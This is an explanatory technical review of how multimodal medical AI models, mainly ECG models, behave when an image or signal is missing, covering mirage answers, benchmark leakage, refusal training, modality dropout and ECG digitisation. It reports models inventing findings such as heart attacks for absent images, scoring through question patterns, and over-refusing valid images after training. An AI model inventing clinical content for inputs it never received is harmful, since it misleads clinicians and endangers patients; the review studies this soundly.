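Four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were missing. The share kept on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. None of the six is an ECG benchmark.

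Part of that accuracy is chance, because a model that picks at random from five options will get 20% right with or without an image. The next table uses Asadi and colleagues' published results for two medical benchmarks with five options per question. Its last column subtracts 20 points from both accuracies before dividing one by the other.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
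|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Without images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro kept much less. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. The figures in the table come from a separate experiment on cleaning up benchmarks, and different settings may explain the mismatch.

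In that experiment, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without its image. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4%. That accuracy is worse than random guessing, so the filter probably leaves too many questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The cleaned benchmark can help compare models, but it understates how well they read images.

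A small text-only model provides stronger evidence that the wording of the questions reveals answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 100,000 chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the large multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned the benchmark's patterns and could not examine an X-ray.

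ECG questions have the same weakness, as ELF's score of about 40 without an ECG suggested. The ECG-QA benchmark includes a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of question. On the PTB-XL recordings, this baseline scores 39.3, compared with 57.7 for ECG-LLM, which reads the signal. On questions that ask whether a particular finding is present, the baseline scores 67.7 and ECG-LLM 76.7. A model that lost its ECG and gave the most common answers instead could therefore appear to keep 88% of its accuracy on those questions.

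A model can also ignore an image that it does receive, and its answer alone would not reveal this. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers with and without the image, as an indirect sign of whether the image had any influence.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Models behave differently when they are told that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images in two ways. They left the images out without comment in one version, and in the other they told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and explain the choice.

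Accuracy fell in most categories when the model was told that the image was missing and it had to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored lower with this notice in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model relies on what the question states when it guesses openly, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if the image were there.

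They present this as a hypothesis about the model's internal workings, which they did not examine. The notice also asked for a written reason, and that request alone could have affected the score.

A lower score with the notice is not a reason for a clinic to leave it out. GPT-5.1 lost accuracy that came from patterns in the test questions, which would not help with a real patient. When the model says openly that it is guessing, the doctor also learns that the image is missing. The result also matters for research, because developers often tell a model to guess when they look for questions it can answer without an image. If the notice lowers accuracy, this check will miss some of those questions.

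### Why ordinary training permits mirages

Training on complete pairs does not teach a model to work from one input. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, extend the argument to models that receive no relevant image at all. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them, and the difference is exactly

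$$I(A; V \mid Q),$$

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly gives the answer away, this quantity is small, and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image.

Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images paired with a refusal. The loss therefore places no constraint on what a model does with such an input. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany the question:

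$$P(A \mid Q, \text{no image}) = \sum_{v} w_Q(v)\, P(A \mid Q, V = v).$$

Here $w_Q(v)$ is the probability that image $v$ accompanies question $Q$, as learned from the training data. Published medical images tend to show something notable, so the average would lean towards disease. This is consistent with Gemini 3 Pro's invented heart attacks, but the averaging is an assumption that Ahmed and colleagues did not observe directly.

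They tested a remedy on ten open models, mostly older ones such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B. In the main training stage, each question appeared once with its proper image and three times with a blank or wrong one, where the correct response was to decline. Mirage rates on blank and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of those that remained involved a real image of the right kind that belonged to a different question. The clinical equivalent would be an ECG filed under another patient's name.

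Training with blank and wrong images also made models decline some questions that had the right image. Across four training runs of one model, it declined to answer for 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images. A hospital would have to weigh these unnecessary refusals against the invented reports that the training prevents. General refusal training did not produce the same benefit, so the blank and wrong images seem to be essential.

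### ECG-LLM without a trace

At least one ECG model has responded appropriately when its input was missing. *ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes an ECG signal and answers written questions about it. The researchers trained it on 679,112 ECGs from four collections. When they gave it no ECG, its output was a request for the missing trace instead of a diagnosis. When they replaced the ECG with random noise, its answers stopped making clinical sense.

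The way Selivanov and colleagues built the model may explain the request. They kept the original weights of the language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and trained only small additions. Every prompt introduces the signal with the words "Here is the ECG:", so a missing signal leaves an obvious gap in the text. Llama's earlier training as a chat assistant may have been enough to make it point out the gap.

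This check was qualitative and reported neither a mirage rate nor the number of prompts tried. Even if ECG-LLM had declined all of ten prompts, its true rate of invented answers could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 refusals in a row.

Random noise is also an easy case because a human reader would notice an incoherent report. A lost ECG is more likely to reach a model as a flat line of zeros or another patient's recording, and the check covered neither.

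The way an application collects answers could hide a model's appropriate refusal. To score ECG-LLM on echocardiogram findings, Selivanov and colleagues let it answer freely and then asked for a final "yes" or "no". A clinical program that used this format and kept only the last word could record a finding even when the model had first asked for the missing trace. Selivanov and colleagues still list overconfident answers among the model's main risks.

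### Models released in autumn 2026

The published mirage rates for general models are for versions from 2025 or earlier, and no Phantom-0 results seem to be available for models released in autumn 2026. Newer models may do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely to hallucinate inputs than previous models.

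*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, includes results for prompts that referred to absent attachments or other missing material. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in the year, avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts were not medical and differed from those in Phantom-0, so the remaining 6.2% can't be compared directly with the rates above 60% that Asadi and colleagues found. GEM, ECG-R1 and PULSE do not seem to have been tested this way, even though hospitals would consult their removal scores and benchmark results.

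## Training with inputs removed at random

*Modality dropout* teaches a model to work with incomplete inputs by removing whole inputs at random during training while leaving the correct answer unchanged. Jin and colleagues trained ECG-R1 with a version of this method and compared it with a model trained without the method. Their comparison is the main evidence on whether modality dropout works for ECGs.

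### Early versions for speech and gestures

Ngiam, Khosla and colleagues (2011), in *Multimodal Deep Learning*, trained a network on speech recordings and videos of the speakers' lips. A third of the training examples had only sound, a third only video and a third both. They replaced missing inputs with zeros and trained the network to reconstruct both the sound and the video every time. With $K$ inputs, there are $2^K - 1$ possible combinations of available inputs, so a single network that handles them all removes the need to build one for each.

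With video alone, however, the single network was less accurate than a network that had received only video throughout. Its accuracy was 59.2% compared with 64.4% on spoken letters, and 66.7% compared with 68.7% on spoken digits. Ngiam and colleagues suggest that the single network also learned features of sound, which may not be the best ones when only video is available. Dropout can therefore fail to remove all of the dependence loss.

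Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *ModDrop*, applied the idea to recognising gestures from video of the hands, motion capture (the positions of the body's joints) and sound. They wanted a network that worked with any set $S$ of inputs, which means minimising the sum of the losses over all such sets:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{S} \mathcal{L}[S].$$

The number of terms doubles with every extra input, so training used one random term at a time. At each step, the program set each input to zero with 10% probability, independently of the others.

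| Missing in the test | Accuracy without dropout | Accuracy with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.77% | 96.81% |
| Sound | 84.10% | 92.59% |
| Video of both hands | 53.13% | 73.28% |
| Motion capture | 38.41% | 92.82% |

Without motion capture, the ordinary network's accuracy fell by 58 points, and dropout recovered 54 of them. Nearly all of the drop was dependence loss, because the other inputs were enough to reach at least 92.82% accuracy. Dropout did not lower accuracy when all inputs were present.

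*A unified representation network for segmentation with missing modalities* (2019) applies the method to a network that outlines structures in medical scans. During training, the program first chooses how many types of scan to drop. Each additional type lowers the probability by a constant factor, so most training cases stay nearly complete. The program then picks which types to drop at random.

### Why dropout spreads the work between inputs

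In the earlier example, a number $x$ reaches a model twice, once through the signal and once through the picture. The signal contributes $ux$ to the output and the picture contributes $vx$. When the picture's copy of $x$ was three times as large as the signal's, training on signal-picture pairs gave $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0.9$.

Now suppose that a fraction $q$ of the training examples have only the signal, another fraction $q$ have only the picture, and the rest have both. The average squared error is then proportional to

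$$(1 - 2q)(u + v - 1)^2 + q(u - 1)^2 + q(v - 1)^2,$$

which has a single minimum at

$$u = v = \frac{1 - q}{2 - 3q}.$$

At $q = 0.25$, both contributions are 0.6, however large the picture's copy is. Without the picture, the output is 60% of the correct value instead of 10%. With both inputs, it is 120%, although training on pairs alone had made it exact. Lowering $q$ to 0.05 brings the output with both inputs down to about 103% of the correct value, but the output with one input also falls, to about 51%.

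Neverova and colleagues derived a related result for a network with one layer. If $E$ is the error with all inputs, $p$ is the probability of keeping each input and $s_k$ is the contribution of input $k$ to the output, the error under dropout is approximately

$$\tilde{E} \approx pE - g\,p(1-p)\sum_{k \neq m} s_k s_m,$$

where $g$ is a positive factor that depends on the slope of the output. The second term rewards contributions that point the same way. With two inputs and a fixed total, the product $s_1 s_2$ is largest when the contributions are equal. An ECG signal and an image plotted from it contain much the same information, so dropout should have a strong effect of this kind on them.

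The model in the example overshoots because it can only add its inputs, whereas a language model's attention layers average theirs. If the signal vectors and the image vectors each lead to the right value on their own, their average does too. A language model could therefore learn to handle the signal alone, the image alone or both together without losing accuracy in any of these cases, though training isn't guaranteed to find such a solution.

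### Interleaved Modality Dropout

Jin and colleagues call their version Interleaved Modality Dropout because it also changes the order of the inputs. For each training example, the program works as follows:

1. With probability 0.5, drop one input, choosing the signal or the image with equal probability.
2. If both inputs remain, swap the two blocks with probability 0.1, so that the image comes before the signal.
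3. Train on the result, with the same target report as before.

The next table gives the probability of each case and the number of examples it should produce in two of ECG-R1's training sets.

| Case | Probability | Among 30,000 written reports | Among 3,948 reinforcement examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 7,500 | 987 |
| Image only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 7,500 | 987 |
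| Both, signal first | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 13,500 | 1,777 |
| Both, image first | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1,500 | 197 |

Earlier methods usually replace a dropped input with zeros. *Training Strategies for Modality Dropout Resilient Multi-Modal Target Speaker Extraction* (2025), which uses a voice sample and video to isolate one speaker, replaces the encoder's output with zeros so the program can skip the encoder. ECG-R1 can drop the ECG signal by leaving its marker out of the prompt, so the encoder never receives a misleading flat line.

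ECG-R1 uses dropout in both stages of training. In the first, supervised stage, the model learns to reproduce target answers. It makes one pass over the 30,000 reports and the instruction data behind PULSE, updating the projectors and the language model while the encoders stay fixed. Each example therefore appears in just one of the four cases. Because the model doesn't see the same report once with the signal and once with the image, it has to learn how the two agree from different patients.

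The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several reports on each ECG, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The score depends on the format, the diagnoses and the supporting evidence in each step. The examples come from the 500 most common report texts, with at most ten examples per text. This stage updates only the language model and leaves the dropout probabilities unchanged.

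Dropout may need to stay on until training ends. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) tracks how much a robot's control model depends on vision, the robot's physical state and language. Vision's share of that dependence fell to 0.19 under dropout but rose again to 0.37 once the dropout rate had declined to zero. A hospital that fine-tuned ECG-R1 on its own complete pairs, with dropout off, might undo some of the model's robustness in the same way.

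### A bound on the worst case

Jin and colleagues also give two theorems for their method. The first concerns the case in which the model does worst. Let $\tau$ be one of the four cases, $q(\tau)$ its probability, and $R_\tau(\theta)$ the average loss in that case for a model with weights $\theta$. Training minimises the average over all four,

$$R_q(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} q(\tau)\,R_\tau(\theta).$$

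If $R_{\max}(\theta)$ is the largest of the four losses and $\alpha$ is the smallest of the four probabilities, then

$$R_{\max}(\theta) \le \frac{R_q(\theta)}{\alpha}.$$

The proof takes one line. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it can't be below zero, and the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. If $\tau^*$ is the worst case,

$$R_q(\theta) \ge q(\tau^*)\,R_{\max}(\theta) \ge \alpha\,R_{\max}(\theta),$$

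and dividing by $\alpha$ gives the bound. For ECG-R1, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the worst-case loss is at most 20 times the average. The same argument gives a tighter bound for each single-input case. These have a probability of 0.25, so their losses are at most four times the average.

Even a factor of four allows a large drop in performance. For example, if a 500-token report has an average loss of 100 nats (a nat is a unit of loss based on the natural logarithm), the loss is 0.2 nats per token, and the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 82%. Without the image, the bound would allow a loss of 400 nats, or 0.8 per token, which lowers the typical probability to 45%. The loss could only be that high if the model predicted every token perfectly in the other three cases, so the real figure must be lower.

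The theorem also holds for every model, including one trained without dropout. With dropout, training aims to reduce $R_q$ because the single-input cases now count in training. Anyone who can measure $R_q$ can also measure the four losses separately, which would be more informative than the bound.

The bound is more useful as a guide to choosing the probabilities. The factor of 20 comes entirely from the swapped order, which a hospital's software never needs to produce. Without the swap, the smallest probability would be 0.25 and the factor would be four for every case. Giving each of the three cases a probability of one third would lower the factor to three, the lowest possible value for three cases. Ngiam and colleagues used that split in 2011.

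The theorem applies to the loss on target reports and doesn't cover ECG-R1's reinforcement stage, which optimises a score instead. DeepSeek wrote the 30,000 reports, so a low loss on them means that ECG-R1 reproduces them well, including any mistakes.

### A bound on disagreement between signal and image

The second theorem limits how far the signal-only and image-only reports can differ. It measures the difference by the total variation distance between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible reports $y$:

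$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no reports in common. Let $\mathcal{F}(\theta)$ be the average distance between what the model would write from the signal alone and from the image alone. The theorem states that

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) \le \Delta_{\text{view}} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_I}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_T}{2}}.$$

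Here $\varepsilon_I$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the *excess risks* for the image and the signal. Each is the amount by which the model's average loss with that input exceeds the loss of an ideal predictor, which assigns every report its true probability given the input. The term $\Delta_{\text{view}}$ is the average distance between the two ideal predictors, and it is zero if the signal and the image contain the same evidence.

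The proof goes from one set of reports to the other through the ideal predictors. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the model's two distributions is at most the sum of three distances: from the model to the ideal predictor for the image, between the two ideal predictors, and from the ideal predictor to the model for the signal. The middle distance averages to $\Delta_{\text{view}}$. For the other two, Pinsker's inequality gives

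$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with $Q$ when $P$ is true. Its average over patients is exactly the excess risk. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, and this completes the bound.

The guarantee is useful only when the excess risks are very small. If $\Delta_{\text{view}}$ is zero and both excess risks equal $\varepsilon$, the bound is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5 nats per report, or 0.001 nats per token for a 500-token report. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.005 nats per report.

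Very small errors use up that allowance. If two words are equally likely at some point in a report and the model assigns them probabilities of 55% and 45%, the extra loss is about 0.005 nats. A hundred such errors add up to 0.5 nats, and the guarantee no longer holds. The excess risk can't be calculated exactly because the ideal predictor is unknown, but a model with eight billion parameters is unlikely to predict the wording of long reports that precisely.

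Much of the difficulty comes from comparing whole reports. Two distributions over reports can be almost 1 apart even if they always lead to the same diagnosis, because they phrase it differently. The same proof works for the final diagnosis alone, which would be closer to what a doctor needs to know. The excess risk for the diagnosis can't be larger than for the whole report, and would normally be much smaller.

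Jin and colleagues treat $\Delta_{\text{view}}$ as negligible, but it is not negligible for the common printout. When the signal supports a finding that the printout leaves out, the report from the signal should differ from the report from the printout. If a model gives the same report for both, one of those reports does not reflect what its input shows.

### Results with and without dropout

The theorems do not show how well the method works in practice, so the ablation, in which Jin and colleagues trained ECG-R1 without dropout, is stronger evidence. They evaluated it on diagnosis accuracy and the three measures of agreement between signal-only and image-only reports.

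| Measure | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, signal and image | 81.99 | 80.29 |
| Accuracy, signal only | 36.77 | 77.91 |
| Relative drop without the image | 55% | 3% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| SBERT score | 0.92 | 0.97 |

When trained without dropout, ECG-R1 lost 45.22 points if the image was missing. Training with dropout raised its signal-only score by 41.14 points, so at least 91% of the original loss came from the model's dependence on the image.

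The comparison also shows that ECG-R1's robustness comes from training with dropout. The version trained without dropout lost a larger share of its accuracy than GEM did, even though ECG-R1 has separate projectors. Those projectors may still make dropout easier to apply or more effective, but only a test of GEM trained with dropout could show that.

All three agreement scores rose as well, though closer adherence to the report template may account for part of the increase.

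The ablation does not report accuracy when the signal is missing. This is an important gap because clinics that keep their ECGs on paper have this problem, and nobody has shown how much dropout helps them. Jin and colleagues must already have the image-only reports from both versions, since they used them to calculate the agreement scores. Grading those reports for accuracy would fill the gap without any new training.

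ECG-R1 also does not include an ablation of the swap, so the swap's contribution is unknown. It does not include a model trained on the signal alone either. Such a baseline might score higher than 77.91, just as the video-only network did better in 2011, and would show whether dropout leaves any dependence loss.

No independent replication of these results seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although the code for ECG-R1 is public. The evidence for dropout in ECG language models therefore comes from one comparison, by the team that designed the method, with one accuracy figure per condition. A gain of 41 points is too large to be due to chance, but it could be considerably larger or smaller in another model.

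### The cost when both inputs are present

Randomly removing inputs during training lowered ECG-R1's accuracy with both inputs present from 81.99 to 80.29. This loss of 1.70 points is larger than the 0.96-point gain from the reinforcement stage, but small enough to be uncertain. With 2,381 test cases, each score has a sampling error of up to about 0.8 points, and the results don't include an estimate of how much accuracy varies between training runs.

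Jin and colleagues divide the gain by the cost and report an "efficiency ratio" of 24.2. That ratio doesn't tell a hospital whether the trade is worthwhile, because this also depends on how often the image is missing. If a fraction $f$ of ECGs arrive as signals only and the rest are complete, the two versions have the same average accuracy when

$$1.70\,(1 - f) = 41.14\,f,$$

which gives $f \approx 0.04$. Dropout pays off if more than about 4% of ECGs lack an image. A hospital could also avoid the cost by running both versions and sending only the incomplete cases to the one trained with dropout, at the price of maintaining two large models.

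Studies in other fields disagree about whether removing inputs during training worsens performance when all inputs are present. *CoLA* (2024), on finding the most prominent object in paired images, holds that ordinary modality dropout significantly harms performance on complete inputs. It instead introduces incomplete inputs in a second stage of training, through an added component whose output starts at zero, so the model begins that stage with its behaviour almost unchanged. By contrast, *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data* (2022) reports that dropout improved results even when both inputs were present.

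Two studies give figures for both sides of the trade-off. *AffectVerse* (2026) compares dropout rates of 0, 0.15 and 0.30 in an emotion-recognition model. *PULSE* (2026), a dataset of body-sensor recordings unrelated to the ECG model of the same name, includes a test on everyday activities with a dropout rate of 0.3.

| Source | Dropout rate | Change with all inputs | Change with an input missing |
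|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 0.5 per example | −1.70 | +41.14 (no image) |
| Neverova and colleagues | 0.1 per input | +0.04 | +54.41 (no motion capture) |
| *PULSE* (body sensors) | 0.3 | +1.9 | +5.6 (no motion capture) |
| *AffectVerse* | 0.15 | −0.57 | About +2.7 |
| *AffectVerse* | 0.30 | −1.95 | About +2.5 |

The changes are in points on each study's own scale, so only their directions are comparable. The gain of 1.9 points with all body sensors was not statistically significant. On the evidence so far, removing inputs at random during training lowers performance with complete inputs by zero to about two points.

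The last two rows need some care because *AffectVerse* emphasises the gap between scores with complete and incomplete inputs, which can shrink when the score with complete inputs falls. The gap shrank from 5.12% without dropout to 0.66% at a rate of 0.30, but part of that reduction came from such a fall. The rest was a gain of about 2.5 points with an input missing, slightly less than at the lower rate. In that study, doubling the rate lowered the score with complete inputs further and brought no additional benefit when an input was missing.

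The amount of training data may explain why dropout's effect on accuracy with complete inputs varies. On a small dataset, dropout can stop a network from memorising chance combinations of inputs, which may improve accuracy. The gesture dataset contained only 13,858 gestures, whereas ECG-R1 was trained in a single pass over more than a million examples and had less opportunity to memorise them. For ECG-R1, dropout mainly halved the number of examples with both inputs. If this caused the 1.70-point loss, longer training should recover some of it.

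Jin and colleagues report results only for a drop rate of 0.5, so it isn't clear that ECG-R1 needs a rate that high. Neverova and colleagues got a larger gain from dropping each input 10% of the time, although their network was much smaller and they had first separately trained the part that handles each input. Testing ECG-R1 at rates of 0.1 and 0.25 would show whether a lower rate keeps most of the 41-point gain with smaller drawbacks.

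The best rate also depends on where the model will be used. A hospital that knows how often each input is missing could train with the same proportions, which minimises the average loss on its own patients. If it doesn't know, or if several hospitals will share the model, equal thirds are a safer choice because they protect against the worst case. *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2026), a study of online product recommendations, found that the advantage of dropout grew steadily as the share of products with a missing input rose from 0% to 95%, which supports planning for high rates of missing inputs.

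### Cases that training did not prepare the model for

A model can handle some combinations of missing inputs that were rare in its training. Neverova and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into quarters and treated each quarter as a separate input. Each quarter had a 10% chance of being dropped, so exactly three were missing in only 0.36% of training examples. Dropout still lowered the error rate when three quarters were covered, from 68.03% to 24.88%. The worst-case bound is far too loose to predict this improvement.

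Dropout helps less with damaged inputs than with missing ones. When Neverova and colleagues added noise to half of the motion-capture data, dropout raised accuracy by only about one point, from 93.31% to 94.28%. The noise had done little harm even without dropout, so there was little to gain. Still, the result gives no reason to expect dropout to help ECG-R1 read a creased printout.

A model can also fail in a case that was very common in training. Truong and Clark (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026*, classified brain tumours from MRI scans, tissue slides and radiology reports. They dropped each available input with a probability of 0.5. Only 51 of the 183 training patients had slides to begin with, so more than 80% of the training examples had no slides.

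| Test patients and inputs | Truong and Clark's system | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 36 patients, all inputs | 0.801 | 0.796 |
| The same patients, slides withheld | 0.642 | 0.744 |
| 18 patients who never had slides, MRI and reports | 0.493 | 0.797 |
| The same 18 patients, reports only | 0.229 | 0.744 |

The scores are F1 averaged over three classification tasks. Missing evidence can't explain the whole drop, since the baseline did much better without the slides. Truong and Clark describe the baseline as using only MRI and slides, but its score on the 36 patients fell to 0.512 without the reports, so the version tested evidently used the reports.

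On the 18 patients without slides, Truong and Clark's system scored exactly the same with and without the reports. It had apparently learned to ignore the reports for such patients, even though reports alone were enough for a score of 0.744. Dropout had produced many training examples with only a report, but the system learned little from them.

With 36 and 18 test patients, a few patients can change these scores considerably. The training set was also small, which limits what the worst-case theorem can guarantee here. It concerns the average loss over all patients, and the 183 training patients give a poor estimate of that average. ECG-R1 had far more training data, so a similar failure on common ECG findings seems less likely. It is more plausible for rare conditions, which have few examples to divide between the four cases. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their reinforcement data are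 concentrated on common reports and that rare conditions need more attention.

Their method also never removes both inputs at once, so ECG-R1 isn't trained to respond when no ECG is provided. The target in ECG-R1's training is always a complete report, whereas the training that reduced invented answers in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments paired blank and wrong images with refusals.

If the target report stays the same when an input is removed, training can teach a model to describe an input it did not receive. Several of ECG-R1's published reports begin by stating that the ECG has a standard speed of 25 mm per second and a calibration of 10 mm per millivolt. These are properties of a printout, and a table of voltages has neither. The training reports, which DeepSeek wrote from measurements and a written protocol without an image, probably contain the same statement. If so, the quarter of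 training examples that included only the signal trained ECG-R1 to describe the scale of a printout it had not received.

This statement is unlikely to harm a patient, but the same thing can happen with clinical findings. If a training image shows only part of the trace, the target report may include an abnormality from the missing part, and training rewards the model for guessing it. Developers could prevent this by editing the target report along with the input. A signal-only report would leave out the paper speed and state that no image was available, and an image-only report would include only findings visible in the printout.

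## Rebuilding the missing input from the one that remains

Modality dropout changes the model so it can work with a single input. A hospital can instead leave the model unchanged and rebuild the missing input from the one that remains. For ECGs, the difficulty depends on which input is missing. Software can easily draw an image from a signal, but recovering a signal from an image requires measuring the plotted line, which introduces some error at every point.

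A signal rebuilt from an image contains no new evidence about the patient, and an image drawn from a signal adds nothing to that signal. Rebuilding can therefore reduce dependence loss but not information loss.

### Drawing an image from a signal

*ECG-Image-Kit* (Kodthalu Shivashankara, Deepanshi and Mehri Shervedani, 2023) introduced an open-source program that draws ECG images from stored signals. It uses the common printout layout by default, but users can choose another and add handwriting, wrinkles, creases, a tilted camera angle or the discoloration of old paper.

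For a model that learned from drawn images, a newly drawn image should be a nearly perfect substitute for a missing one. Jin and colleagues' tests with both inputs used images drawn from the signals, so a clinic with only signals could expect roughly the same scores if it drew the images in the same style. GEM would regain the roughly 21 points it loses without an image. The version of ECG-R1 trained without dropout would score about four points higher than the version trained with dropout scored from the signal alone.

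A hospital that has the ECG signal can usually plot the missing image with a few lines of code, which weakens the practical case for dropout where its measured benefit is largest. Dropout may matter more when the signal is missing.

An image drawn by software has a straight grid, an exact scale and an unbroken trace, which makes it different from the scans and photographs that signals must be recovered from in practice. A scanner can tilt the page, and a phone adds perspective, shadows and blur. Simulated damage can look convincing, and *Knowledge Augmentation via Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that experts could not distinguish images made by one generator, GenECG, from real ECGs. That doesn't show that software reads both equally well, however, and digitisers often do much worse on real paper.

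### Recovering a signal from an image

*Digitisation* means recovering the ECG signal from an ECG image. *Digitizing paper ECGs at scale* describes an open-source program from a Norwegian hospital, Open ECG Digitizer, which works in these steps:

1. **Label the pixels.** A neural network marks each pixel as trace, grid, text or background.
2. **Correct the perspective.** The program describes each grid line by its angle $\theta$ and its distance $\rho$ from a fixed point, using $x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta = \rho$. In a tilted photograph, the angles of neighbouring grid lines change in a regular way. The program uses this pattern to work out the camera's position and straighten the image.
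3. **Find the scale.** It adds up the grid pixels in each column to get a profile $g$, then compares the profile with shifted copies of itself, $R(m) = \sum_n g(n)\,g(n+m)$. The result peaks when the shift $m$ matches the grid spacing.
4. **Identify the leads.** A second network finds labels such as "aVR", and the program chooses the layout that best fits their positions.
5. **Trace the line.** The program cuts apart traces that overlap and joins the pieces that belong to the same lead.
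6. **Convert the units.** It turns pixel positions into times and voltages.

Overlap is a common difficulty in the fifth step, because a tall QRS complex can run into the lead above or below. *Digitization and Linkage of PDF Formatted 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* describes such overlaps in the records of adults with congenital heart disease. Its software avoided the problem by reading the drawing commands in the PDFs.

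For the last step, let $d$ be the number of pixels per millimetre, $x_0$ the column where the lead starts and $y_0$ the row of its baseline. At 25 mm per second and 10 mm per millivolt, a point in column $x$ and row $y$ has

$$t = \frac{x - x_0}{25\,d}\ \text{seconds}, \qquad v = \frac{y_0 - y}{10\,d}\ \text{millivolts}.$$

The voltage formula subtracts $y$ from $y_0$ because image rows are numbered from top to bottom. A scan at about 200 dots per inch has roughly eight pixels per millimetre, so each pixel covers 5 ms horizontally and 0.0125 mV vertically.

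| Measurement | Pixels | Millimetres | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the P wave to start of the QRS | 32 across | 4 | 160 ms |
| Baseline to the top of the QRS | 96 up | 12 | 1.2 mV |
| Baseline to a raised ST segment | 8 up | 1 | 0.1 mV |
| One complete 2.5-second lead | 500 across | 62.5 | 2,500 ms |

Small errors matter most for the ST segment. Placing the baseline two pixels too high lowers the measured elevation by 0.025 mV, a quarter of the elevation in this example. A wrong scale affects every measurement. If the program assumes 25 mm per second for a page printed at 50, it measures a normal PR interval of 160 ms as 320 ms and halves the calculated heart rate.

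### How accurate current digitisers are

Researchers usually compare the recovered signal $\hat{y}$ with the original $y$ by their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_t y_t^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}.$$

A flat line of zeros scores 0 dB. At 20 dB the typical error is a tenth of the size of the signal, and at 10 dB it is about a third.

*Digitization and Classification of ECG Images* (Reyna, Deepanshi and colleagues, 2024) reports on the PhysioNet Challenge, an open competition that drew 62 teams. Krones, Walker and colleagues won, and they describe their program in *Combining Hough Transform and Deep Learning Approaches to Reconstruct ECG Signals* (2024). It rotates the page, identifies each lead with a neural network and takes the average height of the trace in every column. *End-to-End ECG Digitisation with Soft Segmentation and BiLSTM Signal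 Reconstruction* (McIntosh, Lashgari and colleagues) describes a more recent system from Oxford, tested on synthetic images. *Paper to Pulse* describes another, built for a later Kaggle competition, and reports results on 200 ECGs from LUDB. LUDB is a waveform archive, so these test images were presumably synthetic too.

| System | Test images | SNR (dB) | Typical error, relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
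| Krones and colleagues | Challenge scans used for the ranking | 12.15 | 25% |
| Krones and colleagues | Wider Challenge set, with photographs and damaged paper | 0.57 | 94% |
| Open ECG Digitizer | Norwegian hospital scans | 19.65 | 10% |
| Open ECG Digitizer | Phone photographs of the same printouts | 10.47 to 12.19 | 25% to 30% |
| Open ECG Digitizer | Clean colour scans from the Challenge | 7.34 | 43% |
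| Open ECG Digitizer | Phone photographs of paper from the Challenge | 1.05 to 2.03 | 79% to 89% |
| McIntosh and colleagues | Synthetic scans and photographs | 16.89 | 14% |
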